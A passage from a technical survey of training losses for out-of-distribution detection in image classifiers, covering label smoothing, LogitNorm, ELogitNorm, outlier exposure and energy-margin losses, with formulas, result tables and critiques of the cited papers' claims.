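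The difference is about one percentage point, for one architecture on one dataset with a single random seed. Ray also trained the scoring network on 5,000 images from SVHN, one of the three test sources. Both variants had this advantage, but the comparison partly measures how well the scoring network could learn from each set of features. Ray cites contrary evidence from Haas and colleagues (2022), who found that scaling features to unit length brought on neural collapse early and improved OOD detection.

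## Detecting unfamiliar inputs without training on outliers

A loss computed only on known classes can still affect OOD detection, because the same weights produce the outputs for known and unfamiliar inputs. Detection depends on unfamiliar inputs scoring lower than known ones, so lowering confidence does not necessarily help, and a loss that mainly lowers it on known data can make detection worse.

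Besides AUROC, researchers often report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of known inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. Researchers also distinguish near-OOD data, which resemble the known classes, from far-OOD data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near-OOD, while handwritten digits, house numbers and textures are far-OOD.

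Detection also depends on the choice of score. Some detectors use the maximum softmax probability and others use the largest logit. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures how far an input's penultimate-layer features are from those of training examples.

### Label smoothing can improve calibration and worsen detection

In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained WRN-40-2, a 40-layer residual network, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a range of smoothing strengths. The OOD images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), LSUN (scenes), Tiny-ImageNet, and either SVHN or CIFAR-10.

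Label smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength, and stronger smoothing lowered it further. ECE improved at first and then worsened as the strength increased. The strength with the lowest ECE gave higher accuracy than one-hot labels but worse detection. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply beyond that strength.

Lee and Cheon explain this by comparing smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uniform probabilities on a set of OOD examples. Let $H(u,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$ be the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and an output. The two losses are

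$$\text{outlier exposure:}\quad -\log p_t(\text{known}) + \lambda H(u, p(\text{outlier}))$$

$$\text{label smoothing:}\quad -(1-\alpha)\log p_t(\text{known}) + \alpha H(u, p(\text{known}))$$

Smoothing applies the uniform term to the known examples, so in their reading it treats known data as outliers.

The comparison gives some reason to expect worse detection, but does not prove it. If a ten-class network gave every known input a confidence of 0.91 and every unfamiliar input 0.50, AUROC would be 100%. How much detection suffers depends on how much smoothing also lowers the scores of unfamiliar inputs, which the formulas do not determine.

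### Students that inherit detection from a teacher

Soft labels do not always harm detection. Lee and Cheon also trained students on a mixture of one-hot labels and a teacher's output probabilities. The students saw only known images, yet their AUROCs were close to their teachers'. This held even when the teacher had been through outlier exposure. The table gives AUROC in percent for a teacher exposed to Tiny-ImageNet and for two of its students:

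| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | LSUN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.28 | 95.16 | 94.19 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| WRN-40-2 student | 90.95 | 96.03 | 94.50 | 99.94 | 99.78 |
| DenseNet student | 93.30 | 96.61 | 94.19 | 99.94 | 99.83 |

The students also avoided the drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 75.6% and raised ECE from 12.1% to 14.8%. The student of the exposed teacher had 76.8% accuracy and an ECE of 10.6%.

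Lee and Cheon conclude that the soft labels of the wrong classes determine how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs, and that some pattern of soft labels would make it robust to such inputs without training on outliers. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because they do not separate the effect of the wrong-class probabilities from that of the target probability. Both vary from image to image in a teacher's labels, whereas label smoothing gives every image of a class the same soft label.

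The teacher's labels also carry information from the outliers it trained on. In the strongest result, a student detected the OOD test images almost perfectly, but its teacher had trained on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet, two of the sources of those images. Lee and Cheon acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how to produce such labels without a teacher trained on outliers.

### Why newer torchvision models detect less

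Torchvision is a widely used library of pretrained image models. Its second-generation ("v2") models are more accurate than its first ("v1"), but Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found them worse at OOD detection. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the new training recipe raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%. With the largest logit as the score, AUROC fell from 76.5% to 69.2% on near-OOD data and from 89.6% to 76.5% on far-OOD data. With the maximum softmax probability, it fell less, from 76.0% to 72.5% on near-OOD data and from 85.2% to 81.5% on far-OOD data.

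The new recipe changes many things at once. To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, adding one ingredient at a time. Mixup trains on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion, and here it includes CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies a random transformation such as a change of brightness. The supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* gives these results, in percent:

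| Training recipe | Accuracy | Largest logit, near / far AUROC | Nearest neighbour, near / far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 86.37 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 81.59 / 91.49 |
| v1 + label smoothing | 86.87 | 80.74 / 87.25 | 81.37 / 91.14 |
| v1 + mixup | 86.86 | 81.48 / 88.70 | 80.98 / 90.17 |
| v1 + both | 86.92 | 79.85 / 86.75 | 81.03 / 90.29 |
| v1 + random erasing | 86.54 | 82.57 / 90.94 | 81.24 / 90.31 |
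| v1 + TrivialAugment | 87.04 | 82.43 / 91.15 | 81.06 / 90.43 |
| v2 | 88.08 | 78.11 / 85.80 | 82.32 / 90.92 |

Label smoothing and mixup, the two training techniques that change the labels, account for most of the drop in logit-based detection performance. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the logit-based detector's AUROC by about five points on both near and far data, and raised its FPR95 on near data from 61% to 94%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered AUROC by only about one point. Smoothing barely affected the nearest-neighbour detector.

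Unlike in Lee and Cheon's results, the harm did not grow steadily with smoothing strength. Averaged over near and far data from the ImageNet benchmark, AUROC was 87.0% without smoothing, 84.0% at a strength of 0.1, 84.7% at 0.5 and 81.3% at 0.95.

Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the largest logit. For a correctly classified training example, smoothing adds $\alpha(1-1/K)$ to the gradient on that logit, so each step of gradient descent raises it less. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the difference is 0.09. But smaller logits do no harm if they shrink in the same proportion everywhere. Let $s_{\text{known}}$ and $s_{\text{ood}}$ be the largest logits of a random known and a random OOD input, and suppose smoothing reduces them by fractions $r_{\text{known}}$ and $r_{\text{ood}}$. AUROC becomes

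$$P\bigl((1-r_{\text{known}})\,s_{\text{known}} \ge (1-r_{\text{ood}})\,s_{\text{ood}}\bigr).$$

Suppose the largest logit is 10 for the known input and 8 for the OOD input. Reducing both by 40% gives 6 and 4.8, so the detector still ranks them correctly. Reducing the known logit by 40% and the OOD logit by only 20% gives 6 and 6.4, which reverses the order. Xiong and colleagues measured this kind of uneven reduction for smoothing and mixup, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed the logits.

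Their argument explains why uneven shrinkage hurts detection, but not why the shrinkage is uneven, which they only measured. A likely reason is that the smoothed loss acts directly on known examples and affects unfamiliar ones only through shared weights.

### Retraining the last layer

Because the nearest-neighbour results suggested that the features were mostly intact, Xiong and colleagues froze them and retrained only the last layer, without smoothing or mixup. For the v2 ResNet-50, this raised the logit-based AUROC from 69.2% to 78.7% on near data and from 76.5% to 87.5% on far data, while lowering accuracy by only 0.6 points. Retraining on a tenth of the training images achieved much of the gain.

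Retraining the last layer only partly restores detection. It reduced average FPR95 from 85% to 63%, but the v1 model achieved 53%. When smoothing was the only addition to the v1 recipe on the 200-class benchmark, retraining raised far-OOD AUROC only from 87.3% to 87.9%, compared with the original 91.1%. Good nearest-neighbour detection therefore does not guarantee that a new linear layer can recover the lost separation. Smoothing may have changed the features in ways that affect one detector but not the other.

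### Adaptive label smoothing: removing the cap

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the fixed target for the correct class. Smoothing pulls the confidence of known examples towards a value below 1, where it overlaps more with the confidence of unfamiliar ones. They consider equal wrong-class probabilities useful, because these encourage features that identify the target without favouring any other class. Their loss keeps the equalising pressure and drops the cap:

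$$L = -\log p_t + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq m}(p_k-\bar p)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the predicted class and $\bar p$ is the average probability of the other classes. The second term is the standard deviation of those probabilities, and Xu and colleagues apply it only when the prediction is correct.

For output A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), the penalty is zero. For B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01), the standard deviation of the wrong-class probabilities is 0.127, so with $\lambda = 5$ the penalty adds 0.64 to a cross-entropy of 0.36. The penalty resembles complement objective training but uses the wrong-class probabilities without rescaling them first. If confidence rises to 0.999 and the wrong classes keep B's proportions, the penalty falls to 0.002. The network can therefore reduce the penalty either by evening out the wrong-class probabilities or by becoming more confident.

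Xu and colleagues mostly tested near-OOD detection by dividing the classes of a dataset into known and unknown. On CIFAR-10, for example, six classes were known and four unknown. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five such tests:

| Score | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Adaptive smoothing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 38.80 | 38.88 | 36.00 |
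| Largest logit | 29.95 | 38.68 | 29.30 |

Ordinary smoothing eliminated the advantage of using logits, which fits the torchvision results. With softmax probabilities, smoothing had almost no effect on average, but the effect varied widely between datasets. FPR95 improved from 29% to 20% on house numbers and worsened from 4% to 9% on handwritten digits. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, so it can improve while the overall ranking gets worse.

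In a separate test on rice leaf diseases, with a ResNet-50 and softmax confidence, AUROC was 92.4% with cross-entropy, 81.2% with ordinary smoothing and 92.5% with adaptive smoothing. Adaptive smoothing avoids ordinary smoothing's harm to detection but improves little on plain cross-entropy when the detector uses logits. The results suggest that flattening the probabilities of the wrong classes does not itself harm detection. They are weaker evidence that flattening helps, especially since the penalty is almost zero on confident examples.

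### Focal losses give a different result

Focal loss also reduces confidence on known data, but Ghosh and colleagues reported that AdaFocal improved OOD detection. This need not contradict the results for smoothing, because focal loss slows the growth of the logits without setting a target for them, so clear examples can still have larger logits than ambiguous ones. If it slows growth by a similar proportion for known and unfamiliar inputs, their ranking stays the same.

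Wang and colleagues object that focal loss blurs the difference between easy and hard known inputs. It could also blur the difference between known and unfamiliar inputs, which would make OOD detection harder. AdaFocal's reported gain in OOD detection also needs independent confirmation, because Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce its calibration results. Average confidence on known data is a poor guide to OOD detection, since smoothing and AdaFocal both reduce it but have opposite reported effects on AUROC.

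### Logit normalisation

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, address the growth of the logits directly. Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, removes cross-entropy's reward for scaling up the logits. It divides the logits $z$ by their length $\lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k z_k^2}$ before the softmax:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_t/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}$$

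The constant $\tau$ is a temperature. Multiplying every logit by $c > 0$ also multiplies the length by $c$, so the loss does not change. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is therefore zero, which at $c = 1$ means

$$\sum_k z_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = 0.$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the logit vector, so training can lower the loss by turning the vector towards the right class but not by lengthening it.

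Fixing the length of the logit vector limits the confidence that training can reach. Confidence is highest when the target logit exceeds all the others by the same amount, and after normalisation this gap is at most $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau$. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the largest gap is 1.05 and the highest possible confidence is 24%, so even a perfect classifier would have a large loss. Wei and colleagues used $\tau = 0.04$ on CIFAR-10, which allows a gap of 26 and a confidence of almost 100%. At this temperature, unlike label smoothing, LogitNorm does not impose a lower target probability.

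After training, the detector uses the original logits, without normalisation. Their lengths can now differ between known and unfamiliar inputs. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks, with detection results averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Training loss | Mean logit length, CIFAR-10 | Mean logit length, SVHN | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.52 | 91.55 |
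| Cross-entropy + penalty on logit length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.62 | 73.27 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.65 | 96.91 |

The penalty shortened the logits of known and unfamiliar inputs almost equally and made detection worse. With LogitNorm, the logits of house numbers were only a third as long as those of CIFAR-10 images. Short logits give nearly uniform probabilities, so softmax confidence was low on the house numbers. No term in the loss rewards this difference in length, so it must come from how the trained network responds to unfamiliar inputs, which the derivation does not explain.

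On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm reduced average FPR95 from 79.8% to 58.5%. Accuracy stayed about the same on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The six OOD datasets contained textures, house numbers and scenes, so these averages are weak evidence about near-OOD detection.

LogitNorm's raw confidence is far too low, whereas classifiers are usually overconfident. On CIFAR-10, a logit vector of length 1.48 limits confidence to 35%, although the network is right about 95% of the time. ECE was 67%, compared with 3.2% for cross-entropy. After Wei and colleagues applied temperature scaling, ECE fell to 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for cross-entropy, so LogitNorm's confidences were informative once rescaled.

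### Two kinds of feature collapse

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines why LogitNorm works poorly with some other detectors and can reduce accuracy. It describes two problems in the penultimate-layer features.

Dimensional collapse means that the features vary in only a few directions. It differs from neural collapse, which concerns the spread within each class. Ding and colleagues computed the singular values of the feature covariance, which measure the variation along each direction, and found several close to zero in networks trained with LogitNorm. This result is consistent with an earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that normalising the logits made features less useful for new tasks.

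Origin collapse means that the features of unfamiliar inputs gather near zero. This also happened with ordinary cross-entropy, but Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm encourages it. The last layer computes logits from features $x$ with weights $W$ and biases $b$, so

$$\sigma_{\min}\lVert x\rVert - \lVert b\rVert \;\le\; \lVert z\rVert \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\lVert x\rVert + \lVert b\rVert,$$

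where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest singular values of $W$. The biases were small in their networks, and logit length was roughly proportional to feature length. Dividing by the length of the logits is therefore close to dividing by the features' distance from the origin.

This does not prove that LogitNorm pulls features towards the origin, because without biases, shortening the features leaves its loss unchanged. Features near the origin also help a softmax detector, since they produce short logits and low confidence. The problem is greater for detectors that need other information from the features.

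### Scaling by distance to the decision boundary

Ding and colleagues replace the distance from the origin with the distance from the decision boundaries, where the network is undecided between two classes. For predicted class $m$, the average distance to its boundaries with the other classes is

$$D = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq m}\frac{z_m-z_k}{\lVert w_m-w_k\rVert},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$. Their loss, ELogitNorm, is cross-entropy on the scaled logits $z_k/D$. If every gap $z_m-z_k$ equals $g$ and every pair of weight vectors is a distance $d$ apart, then $D = g/d$ and the scaled gap is $d$, whatever the value of $g$. The distance between weight vectors takes the place of $1/\tau$, so engineers have no temperature to tune.

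The new scaling factor is zero wherever the predicted class ties with all the others. With 512 features and ten classes, these points form a 503-dimensional space. In the approximation above, LogitNorm's factor is zero only at the origin. Ding and colleagues argue that this difference prevents collapse to a single point, and they measured a more even spread of singular values with ELogitNorm.

The table gives AUROC in percent with softmax confidence as the score, for near and then far data. The network was a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the rest:

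| Known data | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 92.33 / 96.74 | 92.89 / 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 78.47 / 81.53 | 79.68 / 84.51 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.66 / 93.04 | 83.06 / 93.58 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.02 / 85.23 | 74.62 / 91.54 | 76.88 / 93.19 |

Both losses improved far-OOD detection on every dataset. On the full ImageNet, ELogitNorm reduced far-OOD FPR95 from 51% to 28%, though Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a network for 30 epochs in that experiment instead of training one from scratch.

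ELogitNorm clearly improved near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10. It was slightly worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and the 200-class ImageNet, although the paper claims consistently superior results on near and far data. On CIFAR-100, the decline came from CIFAR-10 images, for which FPR95 rose from 59% to 69%, possibly because near-OOD images share many features with the known classes and so produce strong activations and long logit vectors. The drop could be larger with other detectors. With SCALE, which rescales the features before computing a score, ELogitNorm lowered near-OOD AUROC on the 200-class ImageNet from 84.8% to 80.8%.

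ELogitNorm recovered most of the accuracy that LogitNorm lost. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm's raw confidence still needed correction, since its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 26.7% with the original logits and 1.8% after dividing them by $D$. An uncorrected cross-entropy network had an ECE of 3.3%.

Ding and colleagues also ran a harder test on the 200-class ImageNet, in which the known classes included corrupted photographs and artistic renderings. A detector should accept these images because the network has a correct label for them. Far-OOD AUROC was 66.1% with cross-entropy and 73.6% with ELogitNorm, but near-OOD AUROC was only 54.4% and 52.3%, barely better than guessing. The networks' confidence did not reliably distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar object in an unusual style.

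## Training on outliers to produce low confidence

Except for outlier exposure, the losses described so far don't use unfamiliar inputs, so they don't directly control what the network outputs on them. A theorem about ReLU networks shows how bad those outputs can be. The usual remedy is to add outliers to the training data and a loss term that lowers confidence on them.

### Certainty far from the training data

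ReLU, a very common activation function, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLU units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input:

$$z = Vx + a$$

Each region has its own $V$ and $a$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that if no region's $V$ has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$, the confidence on $\alpha x$ approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows.

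In the proof, increasing $\alpha$ moves the input along a straight line away from the origin, and this line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, the logit gap between classes $i$ and $j$ is $\alpha(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + a_i - a_j$, where $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V$. Except for a negligible set of inputs, one class has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, so its lead over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$. For example, with ten classes and no constant terms, a top logit that leads each of the others by 2 gives a confidence of 0.45. Multiplying the input by 5 without leaving the region raises the lead to 10 and the confidence to 0.9996.

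The theorem holds for any weights that meet its condition, so label smoothing, focal loss and training on outliers cannot rule this behaviour out. Training on outliers can at most push the overconfident region further away. But the theorem has little bearing on photographs, because pixel values are bounded and so an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. Its condition can also fail. If every unit in a layer outputs zero throughout a region, $V$ is all zeros there and the confidence stays constant.

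### The confidence loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a term for outliers to cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log p_t(\text{known}) + \beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(u\,\|\,p(\text{outlier})\bigr)$$

This is the divergence from the uniform distribution $u$ that label smoothing uses, applied to outliers instead of known inputs. Its gradient on an outlier's logits is $p_k - 1/K$, so gradient descent lowers the logits of classes with more than an equal share of the probability and raises those of classes with less. If the network's output on an outlier is A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), the gradient is (0.45, −0.15, −0.15, −0.15). Known inputs still have one-hot labels, so the loss does not cap their confidence.

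No training set can cover every kind of outlier. Lee and colleagues argued that the useful ones lie close to the known data, and demonstrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they trained a small network with 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide, it remained overconfident in areas near the known points. When they instead scattered 100 outliers over a square 40 units wide around the same known points, the network was confident only near the known classes and predicted nearly uniform class probabilities over the rest of the larger square. The outliers covered the smaller square more than six times as densely. Outliers cannot densely cover a space with thousands of dimensions, which strengthens the case for concentrating them near the boundary of the known data.

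To produce boundary examples for images, Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network. A generator turns random numbers into images, while a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an image is real. The generator minimises

$$\log\bigl(1 - D(\text{generated})\bigr) + \beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(u\,\|\,p(\text{generated})\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the generated images close to the known data, and the second moves them to places where the classifier is unsure. Training alternates between the generator, the discriminator and the classifier, which learns to output uniform probabilities on the generated images. Lee and colleagues say that training is guaranteed to converge because every step lowers a shared objective, but the discriminator's step raises it, so the guarantee does not follow.

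They also tested real images as outliers. The table shows the percentage of OOD images flagged when the threshold accepts 95% of known images:

| Known data | Training outliers | Test images | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 |
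| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 |

A digit classifier trained to give low confidence on varied photographs also learned to reject other photographs. When a photograph classifier was trained with house numbers as the outliers, it learned to reject only house numbers and became slightly worse at detecting outlier photographs. Using the generator's outliers worked better for the photograph classifier. The share of LSUN scenes flagged by a CIFAR-10 network rose from 14.0% to 39.1%, though the network still accepted most scenes as known.

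### Outlier exposure with real images

In 2019, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich replaced the generator with a large, varied collection of real examples, separate from the OOD test data. This method is called outlier exposure. For a detector based on softmax confidence, its loss equals the confidence loss up to a constant. Real outliers worked better than generated ones, according to *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019). The method also works for text. Lee and Cheon compared it with label smoothing.

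A recent rerun gives a good idea of how much it helps. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, used ResNet-18 networks and a standard benchmark. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 597 classes of small ImageNet photographs that do not overlap with the known or test classes. For the 200-class ImageNet network, they came from the other 800 ImageNet classes. As before, a lower FPR95 is better:

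| Known data | Cross-entropy, FPR95 near / far (%) | Outlier exposure, FPR95 near / far (%) | Accuracy before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.17 / 31.72 | 19.84 / 13.13 | 95.06 / 94.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.80 / 58.70 | 30.73 / 54.82 | 77.25 / 76.84 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 54.82 / 35.43 | 52.55 / 35.18 | 86.37 / 85.78 |

The gains from training on outliers are large on CIFAR-10 but small on ImageNet, where far-OOD AUROC fell from 90.1% to 88.2%. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, had a far-OOD FPR95 of 25.3% on the same ImageNet task.

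The improvement in the near-OOD average for CIFAR-100 came entirely from Tiny-ImageNet, whose images come from the same source as the training outliers and closely match them. FPR95 was 0.21% on Tiny-ImageNet and 61.26% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than the 59% that Ding and colleagues measured for plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

### Smaller features and higher energy

Dhamija, Günther and Boult proposed the entropic open-set loss in 2018. It also trains known inputs with cross-entropy and outliers with a uniform target. They noticed that this tends to shorten the outliers' penultimate features, since features of zero give equal logits in a last layer without biases. Their objectosphere loss encourages the effect directly by adding a penalty on the length of the features $x$:

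$$\lambda\max(0,\ \xi - \lVert x\rVert)^2 \text{ for known inputs}, \qquad \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2 \text{ for outliers}$$

With $\xi = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, features of length 4 add 36 to the loss for a known input and 16 for an outlier. A known input with features longer than 10 has no penalty.

Short features limit confidence because the logit gap between two classes is at most the length of the features times the distance between the classes' weight vectors. If those vectors are 2 apart and the features have length 0.1, no gap exceeds 0.2, and confidence among ten classes cannot exceed 12%. The objectosphere loss explicitly trains for a difference in feature length between known inputs and the training outliers. LogitNorm produced a similar difference between known and unfamiliar inputs without making it an explicit target.

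Weitang Liu and colleagues chose a different quantity in 2020, the energy of the logits:

$$E = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Large logits give low energy. Unlike softmax probabilities, energy changes when one adds the same number to every logit. For example, the logits (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −10, −10, −10) give identical probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and 0. The energy-margin loss uses this freedom to separate known inputs from outliers:

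$$L = -\log p_t + \lambda\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ E_{\text{known}} - m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2 + \max\bigl(0,\ m_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{outlier}}\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

This loss penalises known inputs with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −10 and −5, a known input at −8 adds a penalty of 4, an outlier at −6 adds 1, and an outlier at −4 adds nothing. An outlier can satisfy its margin without having equal class probabilities. For example, the logits (3, −5, −5, −5) have an energy of −3, which is above the outlier margin, but a softmax confidence of 99.9%. The detector therefore has to use energy rather than confidence.

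Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared these approaches on photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four diseases and healthy. The training outliers were 1,600 ImageNet-O images, selected because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them with high confidence. The table gives AUROC in percent for three kinds of OOD image:

| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
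| Cross-entropy, softmax confidence | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Cross-entropy, energy score | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy-margin loss | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Switching to the energy score after ordinary training made little difference, but training with the energy-margin loss improved detection a great deal. On flowers, which look most like the leaves, FPR95 was 84.7% with outlier exposure and 21.2% with the energy-margin loss. The energy-margin loss also lowered balanced accuracy by about one point, although Shah describes accuracy as preserved.

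Shah leaves the extra-class network out of the ranking and treats it as an upper bound because it was trained on labelled outliers. This is hard to justify, since outlier exposure and the energy-margin loss used the same images, also labelled as outliers. The comparison is still uneven, because the extra-class network started from general ImageNet weights and had separate yes/no outputs, while outlier exposure fine-tuned an already trained leaf classifier at a low learning rate.

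### Adding a calibration term

Lowering confidence on outliers does not calibrate the network on known data. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to do both with two extra terms:

$$L = -\log p_t + \lambda_1\bigl(A - \bar c\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{\text{outliers}}\sum_k \Bigl|\frac{1}{K} - p_k\Bigr|$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean confidence on known training examples and $A$ is the training accuracy. They first train with cross-entropy until accuracy reaches the desired level, then fix $A$ and fine-tune with the full loss. Including the calibration term from the start slows learning, because accuracy is low early in training and the term keeps confidence low too.

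Like other calibration penalties computed on training data, this term stops limiting confidence once the network has memorised that data, because $A$ is then close to 1.

The outlier term replaces KL divergence with total variation distance (up to a factor of two). Papadopoulos and colleagues prefer it partly because it pulls every probability towards $1/K$ with the same strength. Training acts on the logits, however, and there the strength varies. With ten classes and equal probabilities for all but the top one, the gradient on the top logit is $2p(1-p)$ for the new term and $p - 0.1$ for KL divergence, where $p$ is the top probability. At a confidence of 0.99, these are 0.02 and 0.89, so the new term barely corrects an outlier on which the network is almost certain. At 0.20 they are 0.32 and 0.10, and the new term pushes harder. Unless $\lambda_2$ is large, the new term is therefore better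 at lowering confidence that is already low than confidence near 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless report better detection than with outlier exposure on both images and text.

### What the losses estimate

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues showed in 2022 that several of these methods estimate combinations of the same quantities. Suppose training uses known inputs and outliers in equal numbers and with equal weight. For an input $x$, let $r$ be the probability that it came from the known data, and let $\pi_k$ be the probability of class $k$ if it did. The expected outlier exposure loss at $x$ is

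$$-r\sum_k \pi_k\log p_k - (1-r)\sum_k\frac{1}{K}\log p_k,$$

which is lowest at

$$p_k = r\,\pi_k + \frac{1-r}{K}.$$

This is label smoothing with a strength of $1-r$, which ranges from almost zero for clearly known inputs to its maximum for obvious outliers.

The confidence at this optimum is $1/K + r(\pi_{\max} - 1/K)$, so it mixes two questions, whether the input is known and whether its class is clear. A network with an extra class for outliers separates them, because the best probability for that class is $1-r$. The energy-margin loss does too. If $m_{\text{in}}$ is below $m_{\text{out}}$, the squared penalties are lowest at

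$$E = r\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,m_{\text{out}},$$

and the network can reach this energy without changing its class probabilities, by adding the same number to every logit.

Compare two inputs, with ten classes and margins of −10 and −5:

| Input | $r$ | $\pi_{\max}$ | Confidence, outlier exposure | Probability of the extra class | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, probably known | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 | −9.75 |
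| Clear class, may be an outlier | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −7.50 |

Confidence wrongly ranks the second input as more likely to be known. The extra class and the energy rank the two inputs correctly. If every known input had an unambiguous class, confidence would depend only on $r$ and this error would not occur.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly when trained in the same way. A plain discriminator between known data and outliers that shared its features with the classifier did about as well as outlier exposure. The large gap in Shah's results may therefore come more from the training set-up than from the losses. The ideal scores are ideal only for outliers like those in training, because $r$ compares the known data with that particular collection. Training gives no information about $r$ for an input far from both.

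### Softer labels for outliers

Outlier exposure gives a school bus the same target probability for "truck" as for "cat", although a school bus looks more like a truck. Wan and colleagues call this over-softening and argue that it harms detection. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), softens the network's own prediction on the outlier with a learned temperature $T$ and uses the result as the target. If the prediction is B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) and $T$ is 2, the target is (0.53, 0.34, 0.06, 0.06). Another loss term pulls the softened prediction towards the uniform distribution.

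Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the difference between mean confidence on known inputs and mean confidence on outliers. Leaving aside its unspecified remainder, this bound is highest when every outlier output is uniform, yet they conclude that uniform labels make it worse. For a given confidence on known inputs, uniform outputs on outliers also give the largest possible difference, because their confidence is $1/K$, the lowest possible value.

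A second argument derives a best temperature by comparing the softened labels with the outlier's "true" relation to the known classes, which the paper defines as the network's own prediction plus a little noise. Without the noise, the exact answer is $T = 1$, because a prediction matches itself best when it isn't softened. The paper gets a different value only because it uses an approximation that holds at high temperatures.

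AOE also preserves less of an outlier's resemblance to known classes than its description suggests. For any temperature above 1, softening changes every prediction except the uniform one, so repeated training on softened labels still leads towards uniform outputs, only more slowly. A better argument for AOE is that trucks and school buses share features, so forcing buses to uniform quickly may also lower confidence on trucks. The theorem cannot show this because it treats confidence on known inputs as separate from the outlier labels.

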